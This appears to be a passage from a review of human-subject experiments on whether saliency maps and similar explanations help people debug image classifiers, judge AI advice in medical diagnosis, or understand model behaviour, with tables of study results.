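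Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, saw the same habit when they watched 18 practitioners examine a classifier of ten bird species for an hour each. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus. The practitioners could use saliency maps, lists of the features the model used across many images, and a table of its errors. On average, they found 3.5 faults together with a suitable remedy. They concentrated on the model's errors and, unless the researchers prompted them, often forgot that correct answers could also depend on the wrong features. Some found such a fault by accident, when a map of a correctly labelled bird highlighted something irrelevant.

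The maps gave practitioners ideas about what was wrong, but some of those ideas were false. Some people settled on an explanation after seeing a few images and never checked it. Others assumed that whatever the map highlighted for a correct answer was a sensible feature, so they took a spurious cue as a sign that the model was working properly. Only two of the 18 asked how the maps were computed. Since everyone had the same tools, the study can't show how many faults people would have found from the answers alone.

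In a separate set of 18 interviews, *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) found that practitioners overlooked certain kinds of failure and generally didn't use the debugging tools researchers had developed.

Whether maps help or falsely reassure people seems to depend on what they do next. A map that highlights a cactus is a good reason to test the model on woodpeckers without a cactus, and if the map was misleading, testing will reveal this. A map that looks sensible is more dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop looking for faults. The lists of features in the 2022 study partly avoided this problem because they covered both correct and incorrect answers. Five practitioners used them to quickly spot suspicious entries such as "cactus" and "water", without first having to come across a photograph that showed the problem.

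## Experiments on decisions made with a model's advice

In these experiments, people make decisions with or without a model's help, and researchers score the decisions against the truth. For example, a radiographer might judge whether a wrist is broken using the X-ray alone, the X-ray and the model's answer ("fracture, 84%"), or both of these and a map of the area the model relied on. Only comparing the last two conditions shows what the map adds. The model's help stays on the screen while people decide, unlike in the lessons on birds and butterflies.

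### Accepting answers and understanding the model

A saliency map can improve people's decisions without improving their understanding of the model. It may just make them more willing to accept the model's answers, which helps when the model is usually right.

Suppose people accept or reject each answer, and the model is right in a proportion $a$ of cases. People accept its right answers with probability $p$ and its wrong answers with probability $q$. Then $q$ measures overreliance, and $1-p$ measures the opposite mistake, underreliance. Their overall accuracy is

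$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If a map raises both $p$ and $q$ by the same amount $d$, accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\,d$. With $d$ = 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 8 points if the model is right 90% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 3.3 points if it is right a third of the time. In all three cases, people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A map that helped them do that would raise $p$ and lower $q$, so looking at the results for right and wrong answers separately is important.

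People who correctly reject a model's wrong answers still may not understand the model. A doctor can see that a bone is intact and overrule the model without knowing why it went wrong. Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, tested the two abilities separately. For each of 28 photographs of faces, they asked what emotion the face showed and what emotion the model would report. Only the second question tests understanding of the model.

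The 280 participants first studied 14 photographs with the correct emotion and the model's answer, and six of the seven groups also saw explanations. People understood the model better if their explanations named facial movements, such as "lips part", with or without highlighting on the face. But the explanations stayed visible during the test, so some of the names may have revealed the model's answer.

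### Guessing ages

In the largest of these experiments with laypeople, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Each group had about 83 people, who made ten guesses each. Apart from an unaided group, the main groups all saw predictions from the same neural network, and three of them also saw a map:

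- **Real map.** Integrated Gradients, applied to the network that made the predictions. It usually highlighted the area around the eyes and lines on the face.
- **Map from another network.** The researchers had trained this network on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the background.
- **Random map.** Blotches near the edge of the photograph.

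The maps from another network and the random maps both serve as placebos here.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from another network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat the AI", with a cartoon robot | 8.0 |
| Range of the network's top three predictions | 8.0 |
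| (The network alone) | 8.5 |

Seeing the model's predictions clearly helped people, but adding any of the maps made no significant difference. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, so a large benefit is unlikely. It could easily have missed a benefit as small as the real map's 0.4-year advantage. Giving the model a name and a face helped just as much as the real map, so even if that advantage was real, it might not have come from what the map showed.

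The predictions made people's guesses worse when the network was far off and people could have guessed well by themselves. People shown placebo maps didn't guess significantly further from the network's predictions, even when those predictions were poor and a bad map might have warned them. The estimate is imprecise, and the random maps could have moved guesses up to about a year and a half further from the predictions. Some people noticed that the maps were strange but used the prediction anyway. One wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

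Chu and colleagues also tested the maps with the predictions hidden. The maps alone had little effect, but a general guide to what the network relied on (first the eyes and lines on the face, then the mouth and nose) reduced the average error by 1.2 years. Showing the predictions reduced it by 1.8 years. Similarly, in the hotel-review experiment, a list of cue words helped people more than highlighting in individual reviews. But the guide may just be good advice about judging ages, in which case people could benefit from it without learning anything about the network.

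### Accepting or rejecting a label

Saliency maps should be more useful for naming an object than for telling someone's age, which is hard to do from a map of their wrinkles. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested maps on object naming with 320 laypeople. Participants saw a photograph and a ResNet-34 classifier's label, and judged whether the label was right. Half worked with ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 everyday classes, and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds.

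The comparison group had a lot of information. They saw the label and the classifier's confidence score, and before each question everyone read a short definition of the class and saw three typical photographs of it. The other groups also got one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score
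- a placebo map from a program that highlights the most prominent object, whatever the classifier does
- the three training photographs from the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly to the one in question

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
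| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the maps made hardly any difference, while people shown similar photographs did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM maps or the placebo. On the dog images, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than the comparison group. Different breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know dogs, so similar photographs can make a wrong label look right.

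The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images, because the researchers had altered one third to fool it and chosen another third that it mislabelled without any alteration. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on the dog images.

To estimate how people would do with an ordinary mix of photographs, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. This changed the result for ImageNet. The classifier alone, with a rule that accepts any label above a certain confidence, scored 80.8%. People with the label and confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with maps reached roughly 87–89%. The maps seem to add a few points, but so does the placebo, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Most labels in an ordinary mix are right, and people with explanations (except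 the placebo) tended to accept more labels, so part of the gain probably comes from greater acceptance. On the dog photographs, the classifier alone scored 81.1%. People with confidence scores or maps did worse, at about 76%, and only people with similar photographs did better, at 82.9%.

The classifier's label is wrong on every image altered to fool it, so accepting one of these labels is overreliance. On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs rejected 75.1% of these labels, about 4 points more than the comparison group. People shown maps did as well as those shown only the confidence score, or somewhat better. On the dog images, both maps and similar photographs tended to make people accept the wrong label.

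Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision also did the ImageNet task. The five with Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, and the six with similar photographs averaged 76.7%. Experience with maps evidently didn't make them as helpful as the photographs, but the groups were tiny and no expert saw the label and confidence score alone.

In HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants overall, people chose among four classes with neutral names. The study also tested overreliance. In that test, people saw a classifier's answer with an explanation, such as a Grad-CAM map, and rated how likely the answer was to be right. They found about 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. The test had no group that saw the answers alone, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers people would have accepted without an explanation.

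### Eye disease and respiratory failure

Clinicians know much more about their images than laypeople know about dog breeds, so they might benefit more from a map. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation* (Sayres et al., 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded about 1,800 photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. They graded some photographs unaided, some with the model's scores for each grade of the disease, and some with both the scores and an Integrated Gradients map, so the effect of adding the map can be measured by comparing the last two conditions.

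The doctors detected 79.4% of moderate or worse cases unaided, 87.5% with the model's scores and 88.7% with the scores and the map, so almost all of the benefit came from the scores. For patients without the disease, doctors with scores and maps graded less accurately than unaided doctors, though this gap narrowed during the experiment as the doctors got used to the maps. A map always highlights something, even in a healthy eye, and a doctor who looks closely at the highlighted spot may start to see damage there.

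The model in that study was usually right. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether maps would keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a systematic fault. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, some with a normal model and some with a faulty one. One faulty model diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians saw maps alongside the models' answers, so this design also isolates the effect of the maps.

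| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Answer alone | Answer and map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Faulty model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The maps reduced the harm from the faulty models by about 2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have given some protection, but far too little, even though the faulty models' maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, compares this with a recent trial of written AI advice, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan first took a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Those given accurate advice in all six cases averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in three of the six averaged 73.3%. Because everyone took the course, the trial doesn't show whether training helps, but it does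 show that bad advice can still mislead trained physicians.

### Fractures and genetic syndromes

Two studies from 2025 tested clinicians with less accurate advice. Both used versions of ResNet, a convolutional network introduced in 2015.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other damage in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant was assigned three of 21 examinations. The researchers deliberately used a model that performed poorly on these X-rays, getting only 12 of the 21 examinations right. Participants first judged each image unaided, then saw a saliency map and judged again, and finally saw the model's answer and its confidence.

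| | Unaided | After the map | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The design can't confirm that the gain came entirely from the answer, as it appears to, because everyone who saw the answer had already seen the map. The second column shows the effect of a map without an answer, and the third shows the effect of then adding the answer. A radiographer might have noticed a highlighted spot on the wrist, then learned that the model had found damage, and put the two together. In the table, all of that gain would appear to come from the answer, even though the map contributed to it.

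A map without an answer is also hard to interpret. The bright patch marks the area the model based its conclusion on, but radiographers who haven't seen the answer don't know whether that conclusion is "damage" or "no damage". This may be one reason why, in examinations that showed damage, their accuracy fell significantly after they saw the map (p = .015). Seeing the model's answer then raised it above its original level.

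When the model was wrong, the map and answer together lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. Students changed their minds after seeing 23.5% of the maps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. All participants did poorly by clinical standards, partly because they saw the images one at a time and often on their phones, so the exact figures would probably be different in a hospital.

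The second study comes closer to isolating the map's effect. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose children from 18 photographs of their faces. Each child had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists first made a diagnosis unaided. Then 18 geneticists saw the model's probability for each diagnosis, while the other 13 also saw a saliency map and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The difference between the groups shows the combined effect of the map and the region scores.

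The model was right about 12 of the photographs and wrong about 6. The table shows the average change per photograph, where a switch from a wrong diagnosis to the right one counts as +1 and the reverse as −1. Confidence ranged from −2 to +2.

| | Model's answer | Model's answer, map and region scores |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, model right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Diagnosis, model wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
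| Confidence, model right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, model wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

A typical geneticist who saw only the answers gained about 2.3 correct diagnoses from the model's 12 right answers and lost about 1.3 from its six wrong ones. Explanations didn't significantly change this. They seemed to raise confidence when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, but with so few geneticists this may be chance, and the extra doubt didn't stop them from following the model's mistakes.

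One photograph shows how both could happen. The child in it had Kabuki syndrome, but the model gave a different syndrome a probability of 89.5%. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists who saw the map were less confident in the wrong answer than those who didn't, yet their diagnoses worsened more. An expert on the research team pointed out that many clinicians may not know about the eyebrows, and that the child's nose resembled those seen in the syndrome the model named.

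### Bleeding in the brain

The most favourable result for clinicians comes from a trial with brain scans, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In the trial, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees judged whether patients had bleeding inside the skull. Everyone reviewed the same 50 CT scans in three separate sessions, seeing each scan once without advice, once with the model's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the annotations, with up to 6,250 judgements per condition.

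The annotations made people less likely to reject right answers and improved their diagnoses, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. Gaube and colleagues call this a reduction in underreliance. The natural comparison is with the scans that had the answer but no annotations, since people can't underrely on advice they haven't received.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives a larger figure for the trial, an odds ratio of 1.84 for correct diagnoses. It summarises what appears to be the final version of the trial report, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The ratio compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of seeing the model's answer. It also covers only correct advice, while 20% of the advice in the trial was wrong. If people were right about 80% of scans unaided (an invented figure), their odds of being right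 would be 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.84 would raise them to 7.36 to 1, or 88%.

Rejecting right answers did more harm in this trial than accepting wrong ones, perhaps partly because right answers were four times as common. Among 50 scans, someone who rejects a quarter of the 40 right answers makes 10 mistakes, while someone who accepts half of the 10 wrong answers makes 5. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) found the same pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, where AI advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. If clinicians mostly err by ignoring good advice, a map that only makes the advice more persuasive will improve their diagnoses.

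*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* varied whether advice came with a visual annotation and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate with annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI, and those who didn't specialise in reading X-rays benefited most. The design isolates the effect of the annotation, but all the advice was correct, so physicians could have scored perfectly by accepting every answer. Their higher accuracy may therefore not mean that they understood the model better.

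| Study | Comparison for the map | Isolates the map? | What the map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Model's scores | Yes | Little |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Model's answer | Yes | About 2 points with faulty models, not significant |
| Rainey and colleagues | No advice | No, the map came before the answer | Unknown |
| Sümer and colleagues | Model's probabilities | Only together with region scores | No significant difference |
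| Gaube and colleagues | Model's answer | Yes, for annotations | Fewer right answers rejected |

### Can a map help people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for these mixed results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the model's answer. Describing the model's reasoning is not enough, because a person can know exactly how the model reached an answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

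An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but if the model draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* reports that explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler than the task, and so did paying people for correct decisions. When an explanation was as complicated as the task, people had little reason to work through it.

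A saliency map gives people a place to look. For this to verify an answer, they must be able to recognise the evidence once they look there, and the evidence must settle the question. The argument fits several of the results above:

- **Bleeding.** A small bleed is easy to miss in a CT scan, but a radiologist can often recognise it once an annotation points to it. The annotations helped most in difficult cases where there was bleeding to find.
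- **Ages.** Wrinkles around the eyes don't tell anyone whether a person is 46 or 53, so a map that highlights them can't confirm the prediction.
- **Everyday objects.** Maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Similar photographs were more useful. The classifier called one bird, a bee-eater, a lorikeet, and photographs of real lorikeets showed blue and orange patterns that the bird didn't have.
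- **Dog breeds.** Laypeople couldn't tell which features separated two breeds, so neither maps nor photographs let them check the label.

Maps also work better for checking some answers than others. A radiologist can confirm that there is bleeding by looking at a highlighted spot, but has to search the whole scan to confirm that there is none. That could be why the maps for retinal images helped with diseased eyes but not with healthy ones.

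Verification doesn't easily explain some other results. Highlighted words can't prove that a hotel review is fake, yet in the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, LIME highlighting raised accuracy, and even random highlighting helped. The highlighting more likely persuaded people to accept the model's answers than helped them check those answers. Chu and colleagues note that in earlier work on detecting fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. With such a gap, anything that gets people to accept more of the model's answers will improve their accuracy. So explanations can improve decisions without helping people verify answers, but the same persuasion would lower accuracy if the model were less accurate than the people using it.

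In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians could see that the faulty models' maps highlighted irrelevant areas. This should have made them suspicious, but most of the harm remained. Fok and Weld's argument can explain this, because a strange map shows that the model's reasons are bad without showing whether the patient has pneumonia, so the clinician still has to read the X-ray. But this means a map can contain a useful warning that people don't act on, and the argument gives little basis for predicting when they will.

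It is also easy to decide after an experiment that its task did or didn't allow verification. A stricter test would measure beforehand how long people take to check an answer with and without the map, and use the time saved to predict the benefit. The brain-scan trial suggests that checking takes time. Correct, annotated advice shortened reading by only 1.8 seconds compared with no advice, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.071).

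Written explanations from language models may have the same limits. In a study described by DHInsights, they didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses compared with the model's prediction alone, although the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in a study of skin disease led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the benefits and risks of several kinds of explanation depended on the user's expertise. This is what we would expect from the verification argument, since an explanation helps readers check an answer only if they know enough to do so.

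Checking a model's answer mostly requires knowledge of the task. A radiologist who sees blood where the annotation points has confirmed the diagnosis, and a colleague's pencil mark in the same place would have helped her just as much. She may still be unable to predict the model's answer for the next scan.

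## How map accuracy, misreading and user ratings relate to understanding

A wrong map may well mislead people who want to understand the model, because they can't check it the way a radiologist can check a marked spot for blood. Developers of attribution methods therefore try to make their maps more faithful, assuming that people will then understand models better. People also have to read the maps as intended, and experiments have found problems with both steps. Whether people feel that a map helps them is a separate question.

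### Maps that miss their target

Baer and colleagues tested the assumption in their experiment with highlighted curves by giving people maps that were wrong by a known amount. They had to simulate the classifier because nobody knows the correct map for a real one. Each curve was a random walk, a line that moves up and down in small random steps, with 200 points. The researchers added a peak or valley 30 points wide at a random place, and this decided the classifier's answer. The random walk had bumps of about the same size, so people could hardly tell which one mattered without the highlighting.

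The 200 participants came from Prolific, a recruitment website for studies, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. One group saw highlighting exactly over the decisive stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch. At 70%, for example, 21 of the 30 highlighted points lay on the peak or valley and 9 lay beside it. The maps looked equally convincing in all four groups. After the practice rounds, everyone predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new curves.

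| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower with maps that were 70% or 55% accurate than with perfect maps. The drop with 85% accurate maps might be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Reducing map accuracy from 70% to 55% made almost no difference, and the data rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. With 70% accurate maps, people were already close to the 50% they would get by guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

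The averages hide a split. If everyone in a group guessed on all 20 curves, their scores would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.112$$

or 11.2 points. The scores at 55% overlap were hardly more spread out than that. With perfect maps the spread was twice as large, because 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly while many of the others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. Better maps seem to have raised the average mainly by letting more people find the rule.

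Of the 14 people who named the peaks and valleys after seeing perfect maps, 12 were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to match shapes to answers without being able to put the rule into words. At 85% overlap, 17 people named the pattern but only eight of them predicted well, perhaps because the highlighting no longer showed them exactly where to apply it. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and no feature of the curve.

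All four groups saw highlighting, so it's unclear whether the 70% and 55% maps were just unhelpful or distracted people from a pattern they might otherwise have noticed. The simulated classifier also always followed the true rule, so an accurate map of the model was also an accurate guide to the task. That would not hold for a classifier that relies on snow.

Deliberately wrong explanations have done harm in other experiments. In one that Baer and colleagues cite, such explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. But those participants had a model's help, so they may have trusted the explanations too much without understanding the model any less.

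### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

With real classifiers, researchers can only estimate how faithful a map is, for example with deletion scores. In the experiments with wolves, leaves and foxes, Colin and colleagues found that such scores were a poor guide to how well people learned to predict the classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that for the wolves and the leaves, the methods that scored as more faithful tended to help people less. This is no reason to prefer unfaithful maps, because there were only six methods, and they also differed in how coarse or cluttered their maps looked.

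Nguyen and colleagues also found no relationship between computed scores and how accurately people accepted or rejected a classifier's labels. Participants often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could recognise it without the map.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 labelled correctly. They also judged whether it would label six more photographs correctly.

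| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map on the object | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

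Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven scores the researchers computed, but people who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy best. Their lead of 2 to 3 points was small but statistically significant. For single photographs, Grad-CAM significantly outperformed only LIME.

Guided Backpropagation's high score is odd, because the method had failed the randomisation checks by Adebayo and colleagues. Its maps mostly trace outlines, and blacking out the outlines may stop almost any classifier from recognising a photograph. The maps would then get a good deletion score without revealing much about the model being explained.

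Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Everyone could see the original photograph just above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the two pictures in their heads. No group worked without maps, so we don't know whether any of the three methods helped. People were wrong about at least 37% of the single photographs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

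Kares and colleagues also compared the 12 classes within each method. People shown Guided Backpropagation or LIME maps made better estimates for classes whose maps had better deletion scores. But people shown Grad-CAM or LIME maps did better on classes whose maps changed more after a tiny change to the image, which researchers usually count as a defect. With only 12 classes, anything else that made a class easy to judge could have produced these patterns.

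### Misreading the highlighting

A perfectly faithful map still fails if people misread it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people read highlighted text. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with words shaded in red, darker for more important words. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model, which they could tell from its shade alone. The researchers had chosen all the shades at random, so that no kind of word was darker than another on average.

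The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the highlighting correctly. But several things that should have made no difference also affected them:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured box behind it, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length.** People gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences.
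- **Meaning.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly rating how important the word was to themselves.
- **Practice.** Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.

One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, unable to see why a full stop would matter.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then in English with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments, but capital letters and a word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) again found effects of word length and capital letters, this time in Wikipedia passages with both random and SHAP scores.

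Showing importance as bars, separate from the text, removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the biases they had measured. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time, but word length still distorted them in a different way.

These distortions are small for any single word, but they could add up for someone who compares many maps to learn which words a classifier relies on. That person may keep underrating a short, neutral word like "my", even if the classifier depends on it.

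### Placebo explanations

An explanation that contains no information might still influence people if they partly see what they expect in it. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included such a placebo in an experiment with 796 Mechanical Turk workers. In each of ten rounds, workers saw bar charts of the most important features for two models that predicted Airbnb rental prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York rentals and the other from Los Angeles ones. The researchers tested both on New York rentals, so the New York model was always the right choice.

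Some workers saw charts of SHAP values and others saw random numbers. Two more groups saw the weights of a linear model fitted by ridge or lasso regression. Half of each group saw models with 19 numerical features, and the other half saw models with eight more.

| Chart | 19 features | Eight features added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
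| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

In the second version, the placebo group, who saw random charts, chose correctly 60.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that these workers picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, although the instructions had told them not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right in five of ten rounds in the first version and six of ten in the second, which matches the results almost exactly. The placebo group's score is therefore a better baseline than guessing, because it includes what people could get from the rest of the screen. In the second version, the SHAP group scored 9 points above the placebo group, compared with 19 or 20 points above guessing.

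The ridge and lasso charts showed the models' real weights, so they were completely faithful, yet overall they did no better than random numbers. Similarly, in the hotel-review experiment, seeing the true weight of every word didn't help people guess the classifier's answers. The ridge and lasso groups judged different models from the SHAP group. Nobody worked without a chart, so the experiment can't show whether random numbers are better or worse than no explanation.

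The effect of a placebo probably depends on the task, since random highlighting helped people spot fake hotel reviews but placebo maps didn't help on the wolf and husky task.

### Ratings and performance

In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) both asked people whether saliency maps helped them and tested whether they did. They used two models that score how well a pair of images match, one for clothing and one for animals. The 59 participants saw an image and two candidates, and guessed which candidate the model had scored as the better match. An unaided comparison group saw only the three images, never the model's choices. Other groups also saw saliency maps, random maps, or a named feature such as "striped" or "golden" that the researchers' method had picked as the reason for the match.

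| Shown with the images | Clothing, correct | Clothing, called it helpful | Animals, correct | Animals, called it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | | 42.0% | |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Saliency maps | 56.7% | 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Named features | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Saliency maps and named features | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

With images of clothing, everyone who saw the saliency maps called them helpful, although they did 9 points worse than people who saw none. With images of animals, the maps seemed to help. The study split 59 people across seven versions, so both differences could easily be chance. Few people found random maps helpful, so they weren't approving of just any picture. With both kinds of image, people did better with named features than with maps, which fits the complaint that maps show which part of an image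 influenced the model but not what about that part mattered.

In a larger experiment, people preferred maps that had nothing to do with the model. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) used BERT to answer questions about short passages. Participants saw eight questions with answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Some saw the passage with highlighting from Integrated Gradients or a version of LRP. Others saw placebo maps, which were highlighting that earlier participants had made to justify their own answers. The researchers told the people who saw these maps that they came from the AI.

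| Shown with the question, passage and answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79.2% |
| The answer highlighted in the passage | 71.7% |
| Integrated Gradients map | 80.8% |
| LRP map | 72.5% |
| Human-made map | 71.9% |

People rated the human-made maps as more helpful than either kind of machine map, with a gap of 1.2 points on a five-point scale for Integrated Gradients. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, which had only 15 or 16 people each. The group with the lowest-rated maps had the highest accuracy, but it was only slightly above the answer-only group in the first row.

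Across the whole experiment, which also tested written explanations, people who found the explanations more helpful made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.26), as did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). The design partly explains this. People accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so almost all their mistakes came from trusting the AI too much. If the model had been right 95% of the time, people who trusted it more would probably have done better.

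Pafla and colleagues suggest that people approve of a map when it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. The researchers noticed the same habit in themselves while preparing the machine-made maps. If they are right, people would give a map poor ratings for accurately showing a model's strange reasoning.

Other ratings have been just as uninformative. The three groups in the study by Kares and colleagues were about equally satisfied and equally trusting, although Grad-CAM had helped people most. In the experiment with curves, 59% of the people with perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, where people were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed. With perfect maps, people who gave better ratings also tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but with the shifted maps most of these correlations were close to zero.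 People's impressions were therefore least reliable when the maps were wrong.

Professionals don't always like saliency maps either. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about an AI that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. They showed the surgeons one still image with five possible additions to the outlines. The saliency map got the lowest average rating, 3.62 out of 5, and a map of how certain the AI was about each part of its outlines got the highest, 4.18. When the surgeons ranked the displays, they didn't place the saliency map significantly above the outlines alone (p = .071). Several complained that it didn't show whether the AI was confident, or that it highlighted the obvious borders but not the dangerous areas between structures.

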